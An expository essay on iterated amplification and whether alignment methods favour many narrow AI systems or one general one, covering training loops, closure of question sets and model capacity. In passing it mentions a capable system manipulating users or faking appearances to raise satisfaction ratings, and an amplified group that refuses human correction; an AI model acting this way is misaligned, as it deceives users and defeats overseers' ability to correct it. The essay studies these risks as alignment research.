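# Whether aligned AI should be many narrow systems or one general system

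## Iterated amplification and the choice between narrow and general systems

Iterated amplification is a proposed method for training AI systems that keep serving their users' wishes even as they become more capable than those users. Paul Christiano developed it in the late 2010s while working at OpenAI, and many writers call it iterated distillation and amplification, or IDA. *Iterated Amplification*, by Pace and Bird Concept, describes the idea as building weak aligned systems first, then using each one to build a slightly smarter system that is still aligned. A developer could apply the method once, to a single model meant to be competent at nearly everything, or many times, to separate models for law, medicine, programming and other fields. This choice is hard to state precisely because "narrow" covers several different properties and because the method has its own requirements.

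The method addresses a shortage of good training signals. To train a model, developers need some way to tell how well it is doing. In Go, the rules determine who won, and for sorting photographs, people can supply the labels. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) is about tasks that have neither kind of signal, such as setting economic policy or managing the security of a large computer network. No single person can do these tasks, or take in enough information to judge a model's attempt. Waiting several years to see how a policy turned out may allow a fair judgment, but that is far too slow for training. Developers then tend to use a proxy, something easy to measure that usually correlates with what they want. One of the paper's examples is user-reported satisfaction, which a strong enough system could raise by keeping up false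 appearances or manipulating people into giving high ratings.

### Intent alignment

Christiano wants training to preserve intent alignment, which he defined on the podcast AXRP (2021) as the property that an AI system is trying to do what its user wants it to do. In his example, an assistant goes out to buy apples because it believes its employer likes them, when the employer in fact prefers oranges. The assistant is still aligned, because it was trying to get what its employer wanted.

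Alignment in this sense concerns a system's motives, not its knowledge or skill. An aligned system can misread an instruction, overlook a side effect or make a moral error. Christiano allows that it might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He acknowledges that intent alignment does not guarantee safety, and that people would still have to make a well-intentioned system more competent or keep it away from jobs in which its failures would be catastrophic, as they would with a well-meaning human assistant.

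He also calls the definition extremely imprecise. It is unclear what "trying" means for a trained network. Christiano thinks it would be a mistake to equate a system's motive with whatever objective its training optimised. Evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, he argues by comparison, but it would be wrong to conclude that any given person is after reproductive fitness. He considers "what the user wants" the more troublesome half of the phrase. The definition is useful for distinguishing one problem from others, but an engineer could not run it as a test.

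### The training loop

The loop involves a person, H, and a model, X. Suppose H has to decide which of two designs for a city's public transport is better. H asks one copy of X to compare how useful the designs are, another to compare their costs and a third to look for risks, and then weighs the replies. Each question can be split further, so that cost, for example, becomes separate questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city, which are then split again. Weighing the replies takes facts and also value judgements, such as how to trade immediate costs against distant ones. Christiano and colleagues hope that X will learn those judgements along with the skill of making such decisions.

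They write Amplify(H, X), in slightly different notation, for the team of H and the copies of X. The team is slower and more expensive than X alone, but it should give better answers. Assembling the team is called amplification, and splitting the question into subquestions is called decomposition. In the next step, distillation, developers train one fast model to reproduce what the team does. This model replaces X, so H has better helpers in the next round.

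In practice the rounds overlap. The 2018 implementation ran four processes at the same time:

1. The software draws a question Q from a fixed range of questions, the question distribution. H poses a subquestion Q₁, X returns an answer A₁, and the two repeat this k times, after which H writes a final answer A. The software stores the whole transcript.
2. A second model, H′, learns from these transcripts to predict H's decisions: which subquestion H asks next, and what H concludes from the replies.
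3. The software draws further questions and lets H′ stand in for H, with X answering the subquestions as before. This yields a large stock of questions paired with answers.
4. X learns from those pairs by ordinary supervised learning, that is, by imitating the answers.

Using H′ in place of a human saves human time. H′ only has to learn how to divide a question and combine the replies, which is easier than answering the question directly, so it needs far fewer examples. But it must keep learning throughout, because X keeps changing and H′ has to handle new kinds of replies.

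At the start, X answers at random and gives H no useful help. H can answer some easy questions alone, and X learns to copy those answers. H can then split slightly harder questions into easy ones that X can handle, so H and X together give better answers, which X also learns to copy. At every point, H and X together are modestly better than X alone, and their answers keep improving as X improves.

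The number of people X is trained to imitate can roughly double with each round. Suppose H asks two subquestions each time and X contributes nothing at first. After one round, X imitates one person working alone. After two rounds, it imitates a person with two such helpers, or three people in all, and after three rounds, a person with two teams of three, or seven people. After n rounds the number is 2ⁿ − 1, which passes a thousand at the tenth round. This assumes that distillation loses nothing. If amplification adds an amount a to a system's ability and distillation then loses an amount d, a round improves the system only if a is larger than d.

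Once training is over, developers discard the tree of subquestions and X answers directly, possibly by a method quite unlike the one H used. A product that had to run a thousand consultations for every question would be far too expensive.

In practice, the loop works only if a person can coordinate several copies of X so that together they outperform a single copy. Christiano and colleagues point out that the gain can be small. If ten copies do 10 per cent better than one, X still has something to learn from. The copies can also work one after another, so the job doesn't have to be one that can be done in parallel. But some work may be impossible to decompose because one mind has to hold all of it at once. The 2018 experiments, which used a program in place of H on toy problems, could not show how common such work is.

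A gain in ability also does not guarantee that the system stays aligned, and both amplification and distillation would have to preserve alignment. The overseer, which judges and trains each new model, is always the amplified team, so it should be more capable than the model it trains. But the team consists of copies that are each weaker than that model, and someone has to show that many weak judges can together do the work of a strong one. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that if a group of modest reasoners becomes extremely powerful, the power must come from the way they interact. An interaction strong enough to do that, he argues, might also produce a group that does not accept human correction, even if each member does. Distillation carries a separate risk that a model will imitate its overseer well on the questions it sees in training but fail badly on rare inputs.

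### AlphaGo Zero as a small example

The same loop had already produced a champion Go program. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) describes AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned entirely by playing against itself. Its single neural network takes a board position and returns a probability p for each possible move and an estimate v of who will win. Before choosing a move in training, the program explores possible continuations with a tree search of 1,600 simulations, which takes about 0.4 seconds. The network guides the search and evaluates the positions it reaches. The search produces a second set of move probabilities, π, which usually favour much stronger moves than p does.

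The search is the amplification. In distillation, training adjusts the network so that p comes closer to π and v comes closer to z, the actual winner of the game. The quantity that training minimises is

(z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

in which the first term penalises wrong forecasts of the winner, the second penalises disagreement with the search, and the third keeps the network's parameters θ from growing too large. The improved network then guides a stronger search, and so on from a start of random play.

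Silver and colleagues also measured how much of the search's strength the network had learned. After 40 days of training, they rated the complete program at 5,185 on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The network alone, playing the move to which it gave the highest probability, reached 3,055. That is close to the 3,144 of AlphaGo Fan, an earlier program that used search and beat the European champion in 2015. Distillation had therefore produced a strong player that does not look ahead, but it was still more than 2,000 points behind the amplified version, which adds search. Some of that gap arose because the search had five seconds a move in these tests, compared with 0.4 seconds in the first training run.

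Christiano (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, compared AlphaGo Zero with his own proposal and noted a limit to the comparison. AlphaGo Zero can be judged by who wins each game, but iterated amplification has no outside standard, so the only standard for a good answer lies in how H divides the question and combines the replies. Christiano wrote that tree search in pursuit of a simple goal in the real world would not preserve alignment. He was more hopeful about amplification that gives an already nearly aligned system longer to think. AlexMennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, added that people often don't distinguish alignment from capability in a Go program and measure its success on a single scale. The example therefore shows that the loop can build ability but provides almost no evidence about whether it can preserve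 good intentions.

AlphaGo Zero can improve without leaving its domain because its search only applies the network to other Go positions. A person comparing transport plans can't be sure that the subquestions will all be about transport.

### Four senses of "narrow"

Nobody would dispute that AlphaGo Zero is narrow. Most systems are harder to place, because people use the word for at least four properties that need not occur together:

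- Narrow training data: everything the model learned from belongs to one domain.
- Narrow ability: the system is competent in one domain, and its developers and users do not rely on it elsewhere.
- A bounded task: the job has a stated input, a stated output and a point at which it ends.
- Narrow permissions: in use, the system can read, operate or change only a short list of things.

One can learn what data a system was trained on from its training record, and what it is able to do by testing it and asking what people use it for. Whether its task is bounded depends on the job description. The operator sets its permissions by choosing what to connect it to, and can change them in an afternoon without retraining the system.

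The table applies these senses to a Go program, a general model fine-tuned (trained further) on programming, and a single general model given many prompts, such as one that makes it a tutor and another that makes it a travel agent.

| | Go program | General model fine-tuned for coding | One model, many prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Narrow: Go games only | Broad at first, narrow in the last stage | Broad |
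| Ability | Narrow | People rely on it for code, though other skills remain | Broad |
| Task | Bounded: the rules end the game | Bounded (repair this function) or open-ended (look after this product) | Often bounded, prompt by prompt |
| Permissions | Narrow: it returns a move | Whatever the operator grants | Can differ from one use to the next |

The Go program is narrow on every row, so it is a clear example of a narrow system but a poor guide to the others. Its permissions are narrow only because of how people use it. An operator could widen them by connecting the program to a betting account, without changing its ability.

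The coding model is narrow in some senses but not others. Its developers fine-tuned it from a base model, a broadly trained model that can be adapted into more specialised versions, and it may retain much of the base model's knowledge of law or chemistry. It still counts as narrow in ability under the definition above, which depends on what people train the system for and rely on it for. Few products built on a general base model would meet a stricter definition that required the system to be unable to do anything else. The retained abilities do matter for safety, and need separate mention in that context.

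A single model with many prompts is the case most likely to mislead. A customer may see a dozen assistants, each with its own name, bounded job and permissions. All twelve run on the same set of trained parameters, which has broad ability, and any flaw in it is present in all of them. By the ability standard, they are one general system.

In iterated amplification, H might ask one copy of X to estimate costs and another to look for risks. The copies resemble a team of specialists, but they are the same model given different questions. The number of copies therefore doesn't affect whether the method produces one system or many.

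From here on, "narrow" on its own means narrow in ability. A specialist is a system trained to be competent in one domain and not relied on outside it. A general system is a single model trained to be competent across most domains.

### Nguyen's summary and Christiano's reply

The question of many systems or one came up almost in passing in an exchange between Christiano and Chi Nguyen. Nguyen wrote a long summary of the iterated amplification agenda in the summer of 2019, during a research fellowship at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and published it in 2020 without updating it. She had spent about four weeks on it, had no background in machine learning or AI safety, and warned readers that she had preferred being wrong to being vague. Christiano reviewed only the first third to half of the document, so his lack of comments on the later pages, which cover ways the agenda might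 fail, is not evidence that he agreed with them. Nguyen printed his comments verbatim beside her text and noted that they were not an endorsement of any part of it.

Nguyen described full success as a single AI system that improves itself by running amplification and distillation on its own until it is the strongest AI possible. She thought this might take anywhere from seconds to millennia. She also suggested that developers might instead apply the method repeatedly with better and better procedures until something works, or use it to create many narrow, domain-specific AIs. She expected the reality to be a mixture of these, or something else entirely, and did not think the main considerations would change much from case to case.

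Christiano thought the picture of full success was too strong and proposed a more modest end point, the best AI that developers can train with the data, computing power and machine-learning methods available to them. He also clarified that the iteration happens alongside ordinary training and takes exactly as long. These corrections remove much of the reason to see a single system as the natural goal. Iterated amplification becomes a training method that developers could use on any model, and Christiano wrote that he hoped people would use it every time they train a system with deep learning.

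His reply to the passage about one system or many then runs three claims together in a few lines.

He predicts that "we will train many distinct systems with narrower competencies", but he does not recommend this or call it safer. He also does not say how much narrower the systems will be. A few large models, one for software, one for biology and one for law, would fit the forecast, and so would ten thousand small ones. The forecast is about what the systems are able to do, so a single model used with many prompts would not fit it.

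His reason is that separate systems seem to him a better use of model capacity, the amount of knowledge and skill that a model of a given size can hold. He offers no measurement or further argument. His forecast could come true even if this reason is wrong, for instance because hospitals and banks insist on their own models. Developers could also build general systems even if separate ones do use capacity better, because customers find one model more convenient than twenty.

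He also sets a standard of success that does not depend on the forecast. The method has succeeded, he writes, if it produces models that are competitive with the best AI anyone is making, and if the aligned systems "look basically the same as the unaligned AIs" that developers would have trained anyway. Competitive here means about as capable and cheap as the system that the same developers would have trained for the same purpose without alignment measures. Success could therefore mean one aligned general system or a thousand aligned specialists, depending on which the developers would otherwise have built.

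Christiano and Nguyen differ more on this last point than on the forecast. Nguyen counted the method as only a partial success if it led to an AI that excels at some important tasks, such as proving theorems, but falls short of universal competence. Christiano redescribed partial success as the case where aligned systems do not make full use of the available techniques, data and computing power, and so are not competitive, but are still good enough to help people in important ways. His standard compares aligned systems with unaligned ones instead of measuring breadth, so by that standard an aligned theorem prover as good and as cheap as any unaligned one does not fall short, however little it knows about anything else.

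Christiano called iterated amplification "orthogonal" to the question of what form AI will take, which would be true if the method worked equally well on narrow and general systems. But in their 2018 paper, Christiano and colleagues wrote that developers need to train the model on a "sufficiently broad set of tasks" for it to be a useful assistant to the human expert. A system whose training required a broadly competent assistant could still be narrow when it reached users, but developers would have to build the assistant first.

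## How broad a system must be for amplification to work

During training, the model X has to answer both the questions its developers care about and the subquestions that the human H asks while working on them. If developers trained X only on the questions they care about, X would guess at the subquestions, H would build answers out of those guesses, and X would learn to copy those answers. Christiano and colleagues therefore require the question distribution to include every subquestion that comes up as well.

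This is a closure condition. Let D₀ be the set of questions that developers care about, and let S(Q) be the subquestions that H might ask while answering Q. The set of training questions, D, must contain all of D₀, and it must contain S(Q) for every question Q already in it. The smallest set that meets both requirements is

D = D₀ ∪ S(D₀) ∪ S(S(D₀)) ∪ …

where S(D₀) collects the subquestions of every question in D₀. Developers choose D₀, but the rest follows from how H splits questions. A narrow system is enough if this series stops growing while it is still inside one domain. Otherwise X has to be broad, however modest the original question.

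X also has to be trained on each subquestion often enough to learn it. One 2018 test problem uses a permutation σ, a fixed rule for rearranging 64 items. X has to find where an item x ends up after k rearrangements, written σᵏ(x), for k from 2 to 63. H halves k, so σ⁴⁵(x) becomes σ²² applied twice and then σ once. Learning the case k = 45 therefore depends on k = 22, which depends on 11, then 5, then 2. Even if only values of k above 31 mattered, X would still have to be trained on the smaller ones.

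If training drew k evenly from the whole range, only 2 questions in 62 would have k = 2 or 3, although every larger case depends on one of them. Christiano and colleagues instead chose the number of binary digits in k at random and then filled in the digits, which raises the share to one in five if the five possible lengths are equally likely. The distribution also affects how X divides its capacity among questions.

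### Shortest paths and transport plans

In another of the test problems, X learns to find shortest paths in a network of 64 points joined by 128 one-way links. H asks X only two kinds of question:

- What is the distance from x to y?
- What is the first point on the path from x to y?

To find the distance, H checks whether a link runs straight from x to y, in which case the answer is 1. If there is no such link, H asks X for the first point on the path, z, then asks for the distance from z to y and adds 1. To find the first point, H puts that same question to X and gets a second candidate, either by asking again or by picking a random neighbour of x. If both candidates are neighbours of x, H keeps the one closer to y. (The published listing has "closer to z", evidently a misprint, since z is one of the two candidates.)

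The paper calls the checks for links primitive questions, meaning that H gets the correct answer immediately from outside and doesn't consult X. Every other question H asks is one of the two above, so no new kinds of question arise. Any one network allows at most 64 × 64 × 2 = 8,192 questions. A model trained only on lists of links can therefore serve as its own assistant.

Comparing two designs for a city's public transport works out differently. Christiano and colleagues wrote out part of the tree of subquestions, and several branches leave transport within three steps:

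- The total cost of each design depends on how to weigh immediate costs against distant ones, which depends on interest rates, the feasibility of borrowing and the return on other uses of the money.
- Total cost also includes non-financial costs, such as effects on the landscape, the use of space in the city and social consequences.
- The usefulness of each design depends on which groups it serves badly and on what those groups care about most.

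Another item under distant costs is how much people prefer the present to the future for its own sake, which is as much a question for ethics as for economics. The written tree ends there, but H could extend it. For instance, a city's borrowing costs depend on its tax revenue, which depends on its population and industries.

An assistant for this task is not a specialist, because H relies on it for finance, landscape and social policy. But it doesn't need deep knowledge of every field. In finance, for example, it has to estimate what a city pays to borrow, but it doesn't have to price complicated securities.

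Developers could shorten some branches by turning them into primitive questions. For example, H could take interest rates from a central bank's published figures instead of asking X. The AI safety researcher William Saunders reports in *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification* (2018) that Christiano made a similar concession. Christiano accepted that an overseer who sees only small pieces of a text might translate it worse than a human would, but thought the overseer could learn to use human translators safely. This works where a reliable source already has the answer, but it helps less with predicting the social consequences of a tram line that nobody has built.

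The finished product can still be narrow. Once H and a broad X can answer transport questions well, a developer can train a second model on those answers alone, and could use the same broad assistant to produce many such specialists. But the developer must first build a general system, with whatever costs and dangers come with it.

### The 2018 experiments

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five algorithmic tasks, with a hand-written program in place of the human. The table shows how many times they had to consult that program for each task.

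| Task | What X had to find | Queries to the program |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where an item lands after k rearrangements | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | The value of a variable defined through a chain of other variables | 6,000 |
| Union find | The label attached to a point's part of a network | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | The distance between two points | 24,000 |
| Wildcard search | The sum of a function over all inputs that fit a pattern | 10,000 |

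The same kind of model, trained by ordinary supervised learning on correct answers, needed tens of millions of examples. Amplification learned the tasks in almost as few training steps, with far fewer calls on the expert. A model can learn the rule for splitting 45 into 22, 22 and 1 from a few examples, but it needs many more to learn how to compute σ⁴⁵(x) in a single step.

Amplification used about twice as much computation per question. To produce one training answer, the software called X and H′, the model that imitates H, between 3 and 10 times. It then trained on that answer about ten times before discarding it, so producing the answers took roughly as much computation as learning from them.

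These conditions were favourable because the program split every question in the same clean way. The researchers expected realistic tasks to require many more examples.

In the accuracy curves for permutation powering, the amplified team was slightly less accurate at one depth of splitting than X was at the depth below, because each right answer at the higher level requires several right answers beneath it. If an answer needs four subanswers and each is right 95 per cent of the time, independently of the others, all four are right only 81 per cent of the time. If X never learned a subject, the team would therefore be less accurate on every question that involves it.

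The paper does not state whether each task had its own model, but each seems to have had one. Training runs, learning curves and query counts are reported task by task, and the input format also changed between tasks. If so, the researchers trained five specialists, each of which had to assist only with its own kind of problem. The results would then be good evidence that amplification can train a narrow system whose questions form a closed set, but no evidence about subjects like public transport, where questions lead into other subjects.

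### Recursive reward modelling

A related proposal requires less breadth from each helper. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) describe training an agent to earn high scores from a reward model, which learns from a user's feedback to score the agent's behaviour. In the recursive version, the user trains the first agent, A₁, without help, and each agent Aₖ₋₁ then helps the user judge its successor, Aₖ. For the procedure to scale, they write, each helper must have a simpler task in a narrower domain than the agent it helps to judge.

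One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. The user would need far too long to read and judge every novel, so helpers summarise the plot, check the grammar, trace how the characters develop and assess the prose. Each helper deals with one aspect and produces much less text than a novel. Most educated people could do these jobs, and the user can train the helpers on feedback, as they train the agent.

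In the shortest-path problem, X helps with the same questions it is learning to answer, so those questions can refer back to one another in a loop. Recursive reward modelling prevents such loops because every helper's task must be simpler than the task above it. The chain ends in tasks that a user can judge alone, and no helper has to be as broad as the agent at the top.

Together, the helpers still have to cover every aspect of the result. Leike and colleagues warn that an agent might push any unexamined aspect in an arbitrary direction. For example, if no helper considered the landscape, an agent designing a transport system could earn a high score with a cheap viaduct through a park. They suggest having one agent list things to check and another look for omissions. But the second agent would have to know something about landscapes to notice that the list omits them, so it may need broader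 knowledge than any of the helpers. Leike and colleagues also leave open whether narrow helpers' mistakes would grow as one agent trains the next.

Recursive reward modelling does not require the helpers to be separate systems. Leike and colleagues allow them to share parameters or to be copies of one agent. Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, notes that developers could instead use completely different models. But he judges how practical the method would be to train by asking how efficiently it can train a general model for a collection of poorly defined tasks. The method could therefore in principle use a team of narrow helpers, but its analysts have mostly pictured one model in several roles.

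### Summaries of whole books

*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) applied decomposition to a natural task with real human judges. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3, its large language model at the time, to summarise entire books. A simple program cut each book into chunks. The model summarised the chunks, joined the summaries and summarised those, until one summary remained. The judges worked on short passages and did not have to read the book. Reading it would have made each piece of training data more than 50 times as expensive.

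Wu and colleagues point out that all the tasks in this tree are extremely similar. Each asks for a summary of either the book's text or earlier summaries. Breaking a task down therefore produces more tasks of the same kind, almost as consistently as it does for shortest paths. The model at first trained on only the opening 10 to 13 chunks of a book and the single step that combined them, yet it could already generalise to the rest of the tree.

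The set of questions is closed in form, since the model performs only one operation, but the books it works on may be about war, medicine or the presidency of Barack Obama. It could handle this range because GPT-3 had already trained on a wide range of text before the fine-tuning. A system can therefore have a narrow task and a closed set of questions while depending on a broad base model for its knowledge of the world.

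The model's summaries matched human ones in quality for about 5 per cent of books, and they often left out important details or missed the broader context. When a weaker version, trained only to imitate human summaries, summarised Obama's memoir, it devoted two of its few sentences to a woman named Laura who has breast cancer. A model that sees a book one piece at a time has trouble identifying which pieces matter, even when it is given summaries of earlier passages.

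They also tried separate models early in the project, one to summarise the original text and another to summarise summaries. A single model for both worked better, so they used that. The comparison appears in a footnote without figures, and the two tasks were so alike that training on one probably helped with the other. The result is therefore weak evidence against separate models for tasks as different as law and structural engineering.

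### Amplification with a team of specialists

H could send subquestions to different specialist models, X₁ to Xₘ, instead of to copies of one model. Each specialist Xᵢ covers one of m domains and has its own set of training questions Dᵢ. To train the finance specialist, H answers a finance question with help from all the specialists, and the finance specialist learns from the answer. The other specialists learn in the same way from questions in their own domains.

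The closure condition then applies to the team, so every subquestion must either be primitive or belong to some specialist's training set. No single specialist has to cover all of them. The transport specialist, for example, can use an estimate of interest rates that it could not make itself. Together, the training sets must still be as broad as the D of a single general model.

H now needs a way to decide whom to ask. *A Survey on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a scheme of this kind, Decomposed Prompting, which Khot and colleagues devised. A language model turns a question into a short program

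((f₁, Q₁, A₁), …, (fₖ, Qₖ, Aₖ))

in which each subquestion Qᵢ goes to a function fᵢ, chosen from a fixed set, and comes back with the answer Aᵢ. The last answer, Aₖ, is the answer to the whole question. In a team of specialists, each fᵢ would be one of the models.

Choosing which specialist should get a question is harder than it looks in the notation. The cost of disruption during construction could be a matter for an engineer, an economist or a sociologist. A specialist that receives the wrong question may still return a fluent answer, so nobody may notice the error. H′ also has to learn to route questions. If one H′ serves the whole team, it has to know how to split questions in law, finance and engineering, which makes it a fairly broad system itself. Developers could train a separate H′ for each field, but they would then have to collect human decisions in each field.

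H also needs replies that fit together. Suppose design A costs 300 million more to build than design B but saves 25 million a year in maintenance, at today's prices, indefinitely. At an interest rate r, the savings are worth 25/r million today, so A is better if r is below about 8.3 per cent. H asks the finance specialist what rate the city will pay and gets 10 per cent. At that rate the savings are worth only 250 million, so H chooses B.

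But the 10 per cent includes expected inflation of 4 per cent, and the maintenance figures do not. Without inflation, the rate is about 5.8 per cent, which makes the savings worth roughly 430 million and A clearly better. H got the comparison wrong even though both specialists answered correctly.

Copies of a single model could cause the same error, since each receives only its own question, but they have learned the same conventions, which specialists with different training data may not have. Recent recursive designs make such errors harder to spot. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes models that keep a subproblem's working in its own context and return only the answer. This keeps the parent's context short, but an answer of just "10 per cent" gives H no sign that anything is wrong. Specialists would have to return their assumptions along with their answers,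 and H would have to know enough to check them.

Some questions involve several domains. For example, would the city owe compensation to shops that lose trade during construction, and would that change which design is cheaper? H can split this into questions for a lawyer, an economist and an engineer, but the answers affect one another. The compensation depends on the construction schedule, and high compensation might be a reason to change the schedule. Developers can't easily train a specialist for every pair of domains either, because twenty domains have 190 pairs. They could send these questions to a generalist, but then the team would include a general system, even if it is weaker in each field than the specialists.

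Such a team would also be harder to train stably. Wu and colleagues found that each round of training changed the summaries that later steps received, so the model always faced inputs unlike those it had trained on. Similarly, improving the engineering specialist would change what H asks the finance specialist, whose training would then be out of date. Developers would probably have to train all the specialists together, much as Leike and colleagues recommend for their chain of agents.

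### Decompositions that fit only one task

Nguyen also suggested that even if people can split most tasks, each way of splitting might fit only one very narrow type of task, and developers would then need an unmanageable number of methods. She mentioned Saunders's idea of a manual for overseers, in which a safety team works out how to split questions well and writes rules for hired workers to follow. She thought this would probably work only if a limited number of task types were broad enough to be useful.

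The early experiments fit her description. Christiano and colleagues wrote a separate decomposition for each of their five toy problems. Halving an exponent, for example, doesn't help find shortest paths. Cutting a book into chunks works for summaries, but would be a poor way to find a contradiction between the second chapter and the thirtieth.

Unlike the closure condition, this objection favors narrow systems over general ones. If every field needs its own method for splitting questions, a specialist needs one manual, while a general system may need hundreds. The specialist loses this advantage if its subquestions spread into other fields, because it then needs their manuals too. Amplification is easiest for a specialist when its subquestions and the methods for splitting them both stay inside its field.

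As a hard test of whether general methods exist, Saunders asks if a group of people could solve a problem from a mathematics textbook when none of them understood the material and each had only 15 minutes with the book. He also notes that people have implicit knowledge that helps them when they see a whole task but that they can't always divide into pieces. Hubinger sets a lower bar, requiring only that the people who would actually provide the training data can split hard tasks, not that an arbitrary untrained person can.

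H may not have to know how to split every question either. Christiano and colleagues expect that once X is sophisticated, H could ask it to suggest a useful subquestion. But this enlarges D, because X must then also answer "How should I divide this problem?" well in every field it covers.

Whether one model can learn to divide many kinds of problem is partly an empirical question. If each kind took 10,000 recorded decisions, about the number the toy tasks needed, a thousand kinds would take 10 million, so the amount of data needed depends heavily on how well the skill carries over from one kind to another. Language models can now divide some problems without a hand-written recipe. *Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes systems that examine a long text, decide how to break up the work and call further models on the parts. Reinforcement learning on texts of 64,000 tokens (short pieces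 of text) with two target items carried over to texts of a million tokens with eight, a large increase in size but within a single kind of task. The researchers also found that how a problem was divided could greatly affect performance, especially when the problem was dense with information.

Other work trains models directly to divide problems. In *Training LLMs for Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning Elevates Test-Time Scalability* (2026), one model proposes several ways to divide a problem and then attempts solutions under each. The subproblems have no answer key, so the training signal depends on whether the final answer is right, on the reasoning that correct subanswers make a correct final answer more likely. In *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one model writes subquestions without solving them, and another uses them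 to work out the answer. These models specialise by role rather than by subject, and a developer could combine this approach with either a general model or a team of experts.

*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) comes closest to teaching delegation as a skill independent of subject matter. A 27-billion-parameter model solves an arbitrary task, which unlocks the next one, and then has to pass that next task to a fresh copy of itself. It gets two attempts at each task. But the tasks are already separated, so the model practises handing work over without learning how to divide it.

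In *LADDER* (2025), a model generates easier versions of a difficult integral, and easier versions of those, then learns by working back up to the original. This method raised the score of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters from 2 to 82 per cent on undergraduate integration problems. The model didn't need a broad assistant because every variant of an integral is another integral, so all the problems were in one field.

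It also had an automatic way to check its answers. The divide-and-conquer training likewise relies on reference answers, and the relay of tasks unlocks only when an answer is correct. With such a check, a model can try many ways of dividing a problem and keep those that succeed. In the transport example, the outcome isn't known for about ten years, so developers can't leave a model to find the right division by trial and error.

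## Whether specialists make better use of model capacity

A method that may need a broad assistant during training fits awkwardly with Christiano's forecast of many narrower systems. A natural reconstruction of his argument from model capacity has four steps:

1. A model of a given size can hold only a limited amount of knowledge and skill.
2. Different domains compete for that room.
3. Most questions need only one domain.
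4. On most questions, then, much of a general model's capacity is of no use, and separate systems would waste less.

Unused knowledge costs money because an ordinary ("dense") neural network uses all its parameters on every token it processes. Its running cost therefore grows roughly in proportion to its size. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) points out that the best models at programming also contain a great deal of knowledge that coding does not require, such as Roman history and home cooking. But it also observes that the most competent systems in any one domain were general ones, despite this unused knowledge.

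### A worked example

Suppose S parameters hold what every domain needs, such as grammar, arithmetic and common sense, and each of n domains needs another T parameters of its own. A general model then needs S + nT parameters, and a specialist needs S + T. If we invent the values S = 20 billion, T = 5 billion and n = 10, the general model needs 70 billion parameters, each specialist needs 25 billion, and all ten specialists together need 250 billion.

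A specialist is then 2.8 times cheaper per question (70/25). But the full set takes about 3.6 times as much memory to store (250/70), because every specialist has its own copy of the shared 20 billion. These two ratios always multiply to n:

(S + nT)/(S + T) × n(S + T)/(S + nT) = n

The size of S relative to T determines how the factor of ten divides between cheaper running and dearer storage.

| S divided by T (ten domains) | Specialists cheaper per question by | Full set dearer to store by |
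|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 times | no difference |
| 1 | 5.5 times | 1.8 times |
| 4 (the example) | 2.8 times | 3.6 times |
| 20 | 1.4 times | 7 times |
| 100 | 1.1 times | 9.2 times |

If domains share nothing, specialists take far less compute to run than one general model and no more storage in total. The more the domains overlap, the more the specialists duplicate each other, and when the domains share nearly everything, ten specialists are close to ten copies of the same model.

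Whether memory or the cost per question matters more depends on how the models are used. A company with millions of users already runs many copies of any model it sells, so it can keep all ten specialists busy and will care mostly about the cost per question. A small firm that needs all ten domains but asks only a few hundred questions a day would have to keep ten mostly idle models in memory. A hospital that needs only the medical specialist saves on both, because that model has 25 billion parameters instead of 70 billion.

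The argument is strongest when the model's size is fixed in advance. On a device with room for only 25 billion parameters, a specialist fits exactly. A general model of that size would have 5 billion parameters left after the shared part, or half a billion for each domain, a tenth of what each needs.

Suppose developers in this example divided the same 50 billion parameters of specialised knowledge among 100 domains instead of ten. Each specialist would need 20.5 billion parameters, so answering a question would take only 18 per cent less computation than with ten specialists. The full set would take up 2,050 billion parameters, or 29 times as many as the general model. Every specialist needs the shared 20 billion parameters, however finely developers divide the rest. Saving capacity may therefore be a reason to build a few specialists, but it is a poor reason to build thousands.

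### How much a model can hold

The best-supported step is that models have a limit on how much they can store. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured this limit in *Physics of Language Models* by training models from scratch on biographies of invented people. Each person had a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject, employer and place of work. The researchers drew these details at random, so they knew how much information the biographies contained. Specifying a birth date within a 200-year range takes about 16 bits, and specifying one of 300 universities takes about 8. All the details for one person take roughly 50 bits, so those for 20 million people take about a billion bits.

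Allen-Zhu and Li used each model's accuracy to calculate the least information it must have stored. Models across a wide range of sizes and shapes stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, in varied wording. When each fact appeared 100 times, the figure was about 1 bit. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English-language textbooks combined.

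That estimate suggests that the worked example favors specialists too much. Its 5 billion parameters per domain could store 10 billion bits, more than two-thirds of that library. The facts of law or medicine alone would hardly fill them, so T would be that large only if the domain's skills also needed many parameters.

In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured raw storage alone by training small models on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, for a total of 704 bits. One string doesn't help predict another, so a model can do well only by memorising them. As the researchers added strings, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored around 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 strings.

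*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports only about 0.8 bits per parameter in a similar test with random labels. The number of bits per parameter evidently depends on the material and the training set-up, but in all three studies capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. Very large models would also run out of capacity. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that a model would need about one trillion parameters to memorise every fact in Wikidata, a public database, in 100 passes through the data.

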